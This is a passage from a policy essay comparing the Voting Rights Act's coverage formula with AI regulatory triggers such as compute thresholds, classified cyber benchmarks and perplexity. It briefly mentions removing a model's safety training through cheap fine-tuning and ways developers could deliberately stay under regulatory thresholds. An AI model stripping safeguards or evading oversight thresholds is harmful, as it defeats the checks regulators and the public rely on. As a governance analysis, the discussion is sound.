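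These cases fit the dissent's prediction, but they do not show how much of the change came from the ruling, because Wisconsin and Kansas, which Section 5 had never covered, passed strict identification laws in the same period. Comparing formerly covered places with others gives a better idea. The political scientists Catalina Feder and Michael Miller found that after 2013 formerly covered places removed names from their voter rolls at rates 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points higher than places that had never been covered. This difference does not show how many eligible voters lost their registration, since officials also have to remove people who die or move away.

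The evidence on turnout is mixed. Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White, in *Throwing Away the Umbrella*, found no fall in Black or Hispanic registration or turnout after the ruling. Writing in 2024 for the Brennan Center for Justice, which had filed a brief defending the formula, Kevin Morris and Coryn Grange found that the gap between white and non-white turnout had grown almost twice as fast in formerly covered places as in similar places elsewhere. Both findings can be true, because the gap can grow without minority turnout falling if white turnout rises faster. Campaigns may also have worked harder to bring minority voters to the polls after the ruling.

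Research on an earlier period gives clearer support for preclearance itself. In a 2019 study of the places that came under Section 5 in 1975, the economist Desmond Ang estimated that coverage raised turnout there by 4 to 8 percentage points in the long run, because more minority voters took part. So preclearance seems to have worked where Congress applied it, but the majority decided a separate question, which was whether Congress was applying it in the right places by 2006.

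### The proposed replacements

In 2014 Representative Sensenbrenner, who had sponsored the 2006 renewal, proposed a bill with Representative John Conyers that contained a new formula. It would have covered any state with five voting-rights violations in the previous 15 years, at least one of them by the state itself. Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas met that test at the time. The bill never came to a vote.

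Later efforts have centred on the John Lewis Voting Rights Advancement Act. The version that the House passed in August 2021 would cover a state with 15 or more violations in the previous 25 calendar years, or ten if the state itself committed at least one. Three would be enough if the state itself ran the elections in which they occurred. A county or city with three violations would be covered even if its state was not. Violations include court judgments, Section 5 objections, and settlements in which a jurisdiction agrees to change a practice. The Attorney General would apply the formula every year, and coverage would last ten years. The bill failed in the Senate, where it did not get the 60 votes needed to proceed.

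Because the window moves, old violations drop out without a new act of Congress. Suppose a state's cities and counties committed 15 violations between 2001 and 2010, one of them in 2001, and none since. In 2026 the window runs from 2001 to 2025, and the state meets the test. In 2027 the window starts in 2002, the count falls to 14, and the state no longer meets it. The formula also measures what Congress is worried about, whereas the old one relied on turnout.

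But the ten-year term delays the state's exit. If the state came under preclearance in 2026, it would stay there until the start of 2036 unless it won release earlier. A violation from 2001 would then be nearly 35 years old, about as old as the newest election data was at the 2006 renewal. A shorter window or term would fix this, though with a shorter window fewer places would reach 15 violations.

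The count also depends on how much enforcement there is. Only covered places could receive Section 5 objections, so counting objections favours places that were never under review. There have been no new objections since 2013, so newer violations have to come from lawsuits. A state could leave the list because its record improved or because fewer people sued, and no one could tell which from the count alone.

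Congress has not passed any of these bills. In July 2025, Senate Democrats reintroduced theirs as the *John R. Lewis Voting Rights Advancement Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), with the stated purpose of revising the coverage criteria. Alabama Public Radio (2025) carried a report that gave it little chance in a Republican-led Congress. Senators Durbin and Warnock then drafted the *John R. Lewis Voting Rights Advancement Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as a substitute for the text of a bill about a veterans' advisory committee. The League of Women Voters (2026), which supports new federal protections, described the John Lewis bill as the main vehicle over the past decade for restoring the Act. Any version still pending lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

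### Federal voting-rights law in December 2026

Section 5 still has no formula, so it has no effect. Roberts stressed in 2013 that the ruling did not affect the nationwide ban in Section 2, but the Court has since narrowed that too. *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided six to three on 29 April 2026, concerned a congressional map that Louisiana had redrawn to add a second majority-Black district after a federal judge found that its earlier map probably violated Section 2. Justice Samuel Alito held that Section 2 had not required the new district and that the map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander.

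Under *Callais*, a map violates Section 2 only if the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Challengers may not use race to draw an alternative map, and that map must meet the state's political goals as well as the state's own map does. Challengers must also show that party affiliation alone does not explain racial differences in voting. Alito cited *Shelby County* on how much conditions had changed, and gave discrimination from "some time ago" much less weight than present-day discrimination.

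Karlan (2026) argues in *Bang, Bang, Bang* that the ruling threatens to dismantle a pillar of the "Second Reconstruction", the civil rights gains of the 1960s. Karlan had filed a brief in *Shelby County* for Sensenbrenner and others who wanted the Court to uphold the Act. Russell (2026) reports in *How a Supreme Court Voting Rights Ruling Echoes the End of Reconstruction* that the historian Gregory Downs similarly likens the recent losses to the withdrawal of federal protection after the Civil War.

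*Callais* makes a replacement formula harder to write and defend. With fewer successful Section 2 suits, a formula that counts them will identify fewer places, even if officials behave as before. Both recent Senate texts try to address this by also rewriting Section 2. The Court also said that laws enforcing the Fifteenth Amendment must show "congruence and proportionality" between the injury and the remedy, a stricter test than the rational-means standard of 1966. It had left open in 2009 which test applied. A formula with a 25-year window would have to meet the stricter test, and many of the violations in that window come from cases that did not require proof of intent.

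Wang (2026), in *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights*, counts state voting rights acts among the few protections that remain. New York's 2022 act requires preclearance for some local governments, and the criteria for coverage include violations in the previous 25 years. It may become the first real test of a rolling formula, though it does not raise the equal-sovereignty problem, because the state is supervising its own counties.

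### Lessons for designing a trigger

Nobody can test whether a better formula adopted in 2006 would have survived, so the lessons of the case are best stated as claims that people running another trigger could check.

An agency can check whether old data is making its trigger select the wrong group by applying the rule to current figures each year and comparing the result with the group it actually covers. Recalculating the formula in 2006 left Hawaii as the only fully covered state, which showed that the measure had failed as well as the data. If the list stayed much the same each year, the age of the data would matter little.

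**A line that tracks present risk should separate worse cases from better ones near the boundary as well as on average.** The Katz study showed the difference on average, and Williams showed how poorly that difference held for individual states. To test a line this way, a reviewer needs information about cases the trigger leaves out. For an AI trigger, that would mean examining some models below the line in the same way as those above it. If the models below were just as dangerous, the line would be in the wrong place.

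**A working exit procedure releases most of those who qualify.** Congress never knew what share of eligible jurisdictions got out, because nobody checked all the covered places. It is unlikely that only 17 of more than 12,000 were released because hardly any qualified, since many more releases followed once the Court widened the procedure, and most of these jurisdictions were small. But the wider exit did not save the formula in 2013. Exits correct over-inclusion one case at a time and do nothing about the places a formula misses.

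**A legislature that responds to a court's warning will fare better than one that ignores it.** This is the hardest claim to test, since there is only one case and Congress did not respond. Roberts did hold this against Congress, writing that its failure to act left the Court "no choice". Of the eight justices who had joined the 2009 opinion containing the warning, four voted to strike down the formula, two voted to uphold it, and two had retired. A new formula might still have lost, given how little the majority thought of the 2006 evidence. Congress also had less time than the four years between the rulings suggest, because Shelby County sued the year after the warning and won three years later. A legislature that takes longer to replace a formula than a court takes to decide a lawsuit against it will be too late.

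## Training compute as the trigger

The Voting Rights Act's formula failed because decades-old turnout data no longer identified the places where Congress expected discrimination. AI laws use training compute as a trigger, much as the Act used turnout. Judging whether compute is becoming outdated in the same way requires knowing how developers count it and why lawmakers chose thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

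### Counting the operations

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the training text, the computer multiplies each of the model's weights by some number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, which takes about four more. The standard approximation for language models adds these together:

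training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens and released it in July 2024. Multiplying 6 by the number of weights and the number of tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta published. That is almost four times the EU's threshold and well under half of California's.

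Many newer models contain a large number of sub-networks but use only a few for each token, so for these models the formula should count only the weights in use. If a model has 2 trillion weights but uses 250 billion for each token, counting all of them would overstate its training compute eightfold.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Suppose 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run for 70 days (about 6 million seconds) at 40% of their top speed. The total is again close to 3.9 × 10^25 operations. The two methods rarely agree exactly, partly because the hardware estimate includes work repeated after interruptions and the formula does not. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1, and after an interruption a developer has to resume from the last saved copy and redo some of the work. The difference doesn't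 affect Llama 3.1's legal position, but it could matter for a model that the formula puts at 9.8 × 10^25, because the repeated work could bring the total above 10^26.

### What belongs in the total

The formula describes pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text. Developers now do much more training after that. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning used to take a small share of the compute, but when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Much of the compute for reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts, so a developer that counted only the compute used to adjust the weights would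 report too little.

The legal texts settle some of these questions. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.) A recital in the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, lists pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written. Neither text mentions failed runs. For an imaginary developer close to the Californian line, the answers matter a good deal:

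| Stage | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| An earlier run, abandoned halfway | 2 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^26 |

SB 53 clearly covers the first two rows, which leave the developer 5% below the threshold. Counting the synthetic data would put the developer over it, but the statute does not mention synthetic data, so a lawyer could argue for or against including it. The abandoned run should probably not count. It raised the developer's costs, but if nobody used its weights, it added little to what the released model can do.

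In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that cover companies modifying somebody else's model. Such a company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Llama 3.1, that cutoff is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the company cannot find out its training compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

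The one-third rule exempts thousands of small firms that adapt models for their own products. But it can also exempt a company that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama 3.1, more than the amount that makes a new model presumptively risky. Modifications that use a tiny fraction of that compute can also be dangerous. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, using one chip and less than $200. Any compute threshold low enough to catch such work would also catch ordinary adaptation.

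### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and 10^26 applied until the Department did so. The order did not explain the figure. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. In April 2024, Heim noted in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that one model already appeared to exceed the biological threshold.

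President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rules. The 10^26 threshold was meant to last until officials had studied the matter, but California, New York and Illinois made it permanent law without carrying over the Department's duty to update it.

EU negotiators settled on 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023. The Commission explained that this threshold captured the most advanced models then available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The Act's recital describes it as an initial threshold that is expected to change. So the negotiators chose a number to fit a short list of known models, much as Congress had fitted its 1965 Voting Rights Act formula to a list of known states. But Congress had court findings of discrimination in the states on its list, while nobody had shown that GPT-4 could cause the large-scale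 harm the EU was worried about. The better argument for 10^25 was that people understood the abilities of these models least. That was a good reason to look closely at them in 2023, but it barely applies to a model trained with the same compute in 2026.

### What compute does well

Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave the fullest early defence of compute thresholds and expanded it later that year with Leonie Koessler. Heim argued that crossing a threshold should prompt further scrutiny, and that the findings should decide what happens to the model. Heim did not claim that compute measures danger precisely, but a rough proxy may be good enough to prompt scrutiny if it has practical advantages, and Heim listed several.

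A developer can easily calculate training compute as a single number, whereas test scores cover many abilities and go out of date as models improve. Because the developer also knows the number in advance, the law can require precautions during training, such as better security against theft of the weights. Since 2024, the total has become harder to predict at the start of pre-training, because reinforcement learning uses a larger share of compute and developers continue to train models after release.

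Heim also argued that compute is hard to game. A company can tune a model to score badly on one test and lose little, but if it cuts training compute while keeping its methods the same, it gets a weaker model. Using more compute also requires more money, so a high threshold exempts small firms and universities. Heim assumed that a leading chip rents for $1.80 an hour. At that price, with chips running at 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $125 million. A run of 10^25 costs about $12.5 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, so the choice of threshold strongly affects which companies are covered. Neither sum includes staff or experiments, and both fall as chips get cheaper.

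Of the arguments for a compute trigger, the claim that outsiders can check it has held up worst. Heim expected cloud companies, which rent out the chips, to be able to confirm a customer's total without seeing the model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud providers already record chip-hours and power use for billing, and that software can distinguish AI training from other kinds of work with 95% accuracy. But that accuracy was measured in settings where nobody was trying to hide anything, and each provider sees only its own machines. A developer that owns its data centres, or splits its training among several providers, may not appear over the threshold in any provider's records.

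Regulators in the EU, the United States and the UK have therefore relied on the figures that developers report, with no independent technical check. Chips that kept a tamper-proof count of their own operations would provide one, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. For now, an official with legal powers could check a figure by demanding the developer's logs and invoices, but cannot confirm it from outside.

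### How the link to capability weakens

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in July 2024. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and that lawmakers overestimate how well anyone can predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run. Small models kept outperforming larger ones released a year or two earlier.

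Hooker and Heim disagree less than they seem to. Heim claims that less compute means a weaker model "for a given architecture and algorithm", that is, among models built with the same methods. Hooker's objection concerns what happens when the methods change. Both can be right. If they are, compute indicates fairly well which of this year's models are strongest, but it is a poor way to compare them with models from 2023, and a fixed statutory threshold depends on that comparison.

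Training compute is a worse guide to capability when methods improve faster. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP takes 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. By then, a developer could match a model that exceeded California's threshold with one well below the EU's.

Threefold is close to the central estimate that researchers at Epoch AI published in 2024. They found that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months. Their range of plausible values ran from five to 14 months, and over three years that makes a large difference:

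| Compute needed halves every | Fall in one year | What needed 10^26 FLOP needs after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 |

At the slowest rate, the equivalent model is still above the EU's threshold after three years, and at the fastest it is about one-fifteenth of the threshold. A legislature that wanted to lower its threshold in step with progress would not know how far to lower it. The estimate also covers progress only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. It measures how well models predict text, which is different from whether they can help with a cyberattack.

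A more efficient chip makes 10^25 operations cheaper, so more companies can afford them, but only better training methods change what a model trained with a given amount of compute can do. The AI Act directs the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it amends the threshold, and Heim thinks this is a mistake.

**Distillation** weakens the proxy even among models of the same year. Suppose a developer has a very large model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and using a trillion weights at a time. Having it write a trillion tokens of worked answers takes about 2 × 10^24 operations, since generating text needs only the two forward operations per weight. The developer then trains a small model with 20 billion weights on those answers and 9 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The small model's total, including the synthetic data, is 3.2 × 10^24, which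 is below both thresholds. The small model gains some of the large model's skill, but neither SB 53 nor the EU's recital expressly adds the 2 × 10^26 used to train the large model.

**Heavy computation at the time of use** can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. A model that solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts looks harmless in a test that allows one attempt. If the user can run it 300 times and recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success is 95%. A successful break-in to a computer system is easy to recognise, so this matters for some of the abilities that worry governments most. Reasoning models do something similar within a single answer, by working through a problem at length before replying.

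*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU's threshold, the 2023 US executive order and the UK's voluntary arrangements all disregard computation at the time of use. Ansari suggests, for example, that a capability which needs 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference with repeated attempts. Nobody has measured that ratio in general, and it surely varies by task. Ansari also describes work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could deliberately stay under a threshold. The developer can do more computation at the time of use, fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, or train a small model first and then enlarge it.

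Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability among the most advanced models, but still recommends keeping compute thresholds as a first filter. That is defensible for the lighter duties if officials have another way to reach the models the filter misses. If a compute threshold were the only trigger for prior approval, developers could legally avoid approval for any distilled or heavily sampled model.

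### How many models cross the lines

Lawmakers set both thresholds with a handful of models in mind. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26, based on Epoch AI's data. Many of the compute figures are estimates, because leading developers have largely stopped publishing how much they use.

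Kumar and Manning forecast the numbers up to the end of 2028. They first projected that the total compute the world devotes to AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that, with the rest going to experiments and to running models for users. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, about 90% of training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest.

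| | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast ranges are wide partly because nobody knows how concentrated the industry will be. If the largest training run of a year takes half of all training compute, at most two developers can work at that scale, but if it takes 5%, as many as 20 can. Even the low end of the forecast has more than 20 times as many models above 10^26 as there were in April 2025. The choice between the EU's threshold and California's would also matter less over time. In 2025, only one in 15 of the models above the EU's threshold was also above California's, and by the end of 2028 about half would be.

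These are not forecasts of how many models each law will cover. The EU does not regulate models available only elsewhere, such as some Chinese ones, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose models. Both exclusions would lower the number. But the forecast leaves out modified models, some of which could count as new under the one-third rule, and Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, so Kumar and Manning think their medians are more likely too low than too high. Their forecast is also 19 months old and is based on spending patterns from before reinforcement learning and customer use took up so much of developers' computing.

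The right response to the growing count depends on the line's purpose. A line that marks a level of capability has to fall as methods improve, while one that tracks the most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow. The largest model of 2023, Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A commentator on the forum LessWrong, in *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, estimates that one of the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10^27, or 26 times as much. With that figure, and with methods improving threefold a year, each line of 2023 would have to move as follows:

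| Line in 2023 | In 2026, to mark the same capability | In 2026, to keep the same distance from the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^27 |

The answers in each row differ by a factor of about 700. Both inputs are uncertain, but no plausible values would make the two columns agree. Most proposals favour the right-hand column. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who wrote the most detailed technical defence of the EU's approach, want the Commission to raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the workload manageable, but each year it would also exempt models with abilities that had seemed alarming enough to review the year before.

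In 2006, Congress renewed the Voting Rights Act's coverage formula without deciding what it was now supposed to measure. Lawmakers who leave the 10^26 compute threshold unchanged will be avoiding a similar choice, because a fixed threshold gradually stops serving either purpose.

### The dispute over a federal line at 10^25

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that had leaked from Congress. The AI developer Anthropic had written the draft and was circulating it among lawmakers. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would require independent evaluators to check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in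 damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also override some state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). A single federal threshold would therefore replace the three states' training-compute thresholds of 10^26.

That line was 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train the leading models. The day after the leak, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to it in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces. Sacks allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".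 On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so the rules would strengthen the companies already in the lead.

Supporters can answer by citing the framework on which the bill is based, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June. It would apply the rules only to models above 10^25 FLOP from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. In a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the leaked draft as a translation of that framework into legislative language. He responded mainly to other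 criticisms, above all from safety advocates who thought the draft made dangerous models too hard to block, and promised to revise the section on state laws.

A company test of that kind answers most of the objection about start-ups. Sacks has a point if compute is the only test, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs perhaps $12 million or less. But the rules would not cover a firm that trains one such model and has $30 million in revenue, and a firm that spends more than $1 billion on AI research is hardly small. "Most of Silicon Valley" also seems inconsistent with the forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide by the end of 2028, many from the same few developers. His "eventually" could refer to a later date, though, and over time growth and inflation will cause more firms to exceed a fixed dollar threshold, much as larger training runs cause more models to exceed a fixed compute threshold.

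The company test does not settle the question in the heading of Sacks's post. Frontier models now use more than 10^25 FLOP. But if methods have improved threefold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would have been, and that is more than five times the compute of the largest model that existed then. Whether the threshold is out of date depends on why someone thought GPT-4 needed review in 2023. If the reason was what GPT-4 could do, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today should be reviewed too. If the reason was that GPT-4 was ahead of every other model, Sacks is right that the threshold is out of date. Sacks assumes the second reason, while most of the bill's critics on the safety side hold the first.

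A low threshold is easier to accept under this bill than it would be under preclearance. A model that crossed 10^25 would be evaluated, but it would stay on the market unless the Department won its case in court with evidence about that model. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have to go through an evaluation but would not have to wait for permission. The draft provides less well for change. Hashim calls it "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With the state laws overridden, stronger rules could come only from Congress.

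## Tested capability, company size and official designation as triggers

Lawmakers who think training compute is no longer a good enough indicator of danger can instead base duties on a model's test results, its traits, its developer's size or an official's decision. These triggers differ in what they measure, when the result is known, who can check it and how well they hold up over time. Developers know their training compute early, but a FLOP threshold holds up poorly over time. Most of the alternatives are more closely tied to danger, but their results come later or are harder to check.

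### Executive Order 14409 and its classified test

A capability test measures the risk more directly than compute does. To test for cyberattack risk, an evaluator might give the model a program with a hidden flaw and see whether it can find the flaw, write code that exploits it and take control of the machine. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them.

The White House order of June 2026 gave federal agencies 60 days to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. Agencies share their assessments with developers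 and researchers only "as appropriate".

The order also called for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to "other trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure companies, which get it early to strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

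On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had finished the framework on time. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and the threshold is also secret, but *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) points out that nothing in the order classifies the framework. The official replied that the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified. Companies reviewed the text at the White House on 4 August, but the administration had still not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

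Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people briefed on the August meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. (A closed model's developer keeps the weights private and sells access, while an open-weight model's developer publishes the weights for anyone to run and modify.) If that account is right, the framework covers fewer models than the cyber threshold alone would. A closed model could score above the threshold and still be excluded because better models exist. The bar for "state-of-the-art" also rises as models improve, as does a compute threshold tied to the largest training run.

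Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That makes the test more accurate, because the government examines nearly the same product customers will get. But a developer that learns of a problem on day 30 has little time to fix it without delaying the launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may also be too short to find the risks.

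Leaving open-weight models out of Trump's AI framework is harder to justify on safety grounds. A company can withdraw or patch a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so review before release matters more for open models. The usual explanation for the exclusion concerns Chinese developers, but the framework could still have covered American open models. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese open models. He is probably right that a voluntary American scheme has no influence over their developers.

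Epoch AI estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). If the gap stays that size, a hacking ability that officials examine for 30 days in a closed model will appear about half a year later in an unreviewed model that anyone can download. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending reviews to open models.

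The trigger also works only for models that developers submit. Companies that have not seen the threshold cannot tell whether they are near it. Firms that the White House did not brief may stay away because they know too little about the process, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

### Secrecy and the single judge

The best reasons for secrecy concern the test tasks. Publishing them would show attackers which techniques the NSA considers most useful, and might reveal unpatched software flaws. Developers could also train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer measure the same thing. These reasons apply less well to the threshold. If the tasks stay secret, an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that the threshold is half of them, although a developer might then aim just below it. The reasons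 hardly apply at all to the rules on how the government stores a company's model or who qualifies as a trusted partner.

In September, a coalition of 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, drew a similar distinction in a letter to the president (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition accepts that the government may withhold some portions of the framework for confidentiality or national security, but it asks for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. It also complains that a framework only the largest companies have seen may favour them.

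The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's power both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, which leaves no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. Publication alone would not fix this. Mistakes are easy to make. If a model declines a hacking task because of its safety training and the scoring program records a failure, the model will look incapable, even though somebody who got around the safety training could use the ability. A developer who is told only the verdict would have no reason to question it.

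Courts could not review the findings behind the Voting Rights Act's formula either, but officials published those findings, which rested on census statistics and state laws. A judgement about a model's hacking ability is far more open to dispute, and it stays secret.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. They have secure facilities and suitable staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Federal officials would still make the final decision. Such an assessor would probably notice the scoring error above. But the centres the Federation names already work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency whose standard they were checking.

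Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, said that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

### How fast tests saturate

An accurate test can become useless soon after officials adopt it. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of especially hard problems, to its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The best models now score too close to the top for the test to distinguish between them.

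If a law passed in July 2025 had required review of any model that scored above 50% on the test, it would have covered no models the day it passed and at least the leading model 14 months later. The threshold would still be a sound indicator of danger, but officials could not use the test to set a higher one, or to distinguish a model that scores just above 97% from a far more capable one.

Replacing a saturated test with a harder one would require a new threshold, because a score of 50% on the harder test would indicate a different level of capability. One way to set an equivalent threshold is to run several older models on the new test. If two of them scored just above the old threshold and two just below, the new threshold should fall between the two pairs' scores on the new test. The word "maintain" in Executive Order 14409 suggests that the NSA must keep its benchmark current, but the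 order sets no schedule, and outsiders cannot see whether the tasks have saturated.

Small tests also introduce sampling error. If the threshold is 50% and a model can solve 57% of all problems of some type, it will score below the threshold on about one in eight random draws of 50 problems. The rule must also specify how many attempts the model gets and which tools it may use, since repeated attempts can turn a likely failure into a likely pass.

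### Perplexity, a general measure

A single measure of general ability would spare officials from writing new tests every year. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

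Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. For a passage of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 gives a score of 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would score 2. No model can reach 1 on ordinary new writing, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

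Perplexity reflects ability because predicting text often requires understanding it. For example, following a proof helps a model guess the next line. Developers can calculate perplexity throughout training, so they know it before anyone tests the finished model. Perplexity also corrects one weakness of compute as a measure, because a model gets the same score if a better training method produces the same perplexity with a tenth of the FLOP.

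Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare across models because they divide text into tokens differently. The same passage may be 300 tokens for one model and 240 for another. If both predict the passage equally well overall, the first might score 4 and the second about 5.7, so evaluators have to convert the results to a score per character. They also need text that none of the models saw in training.

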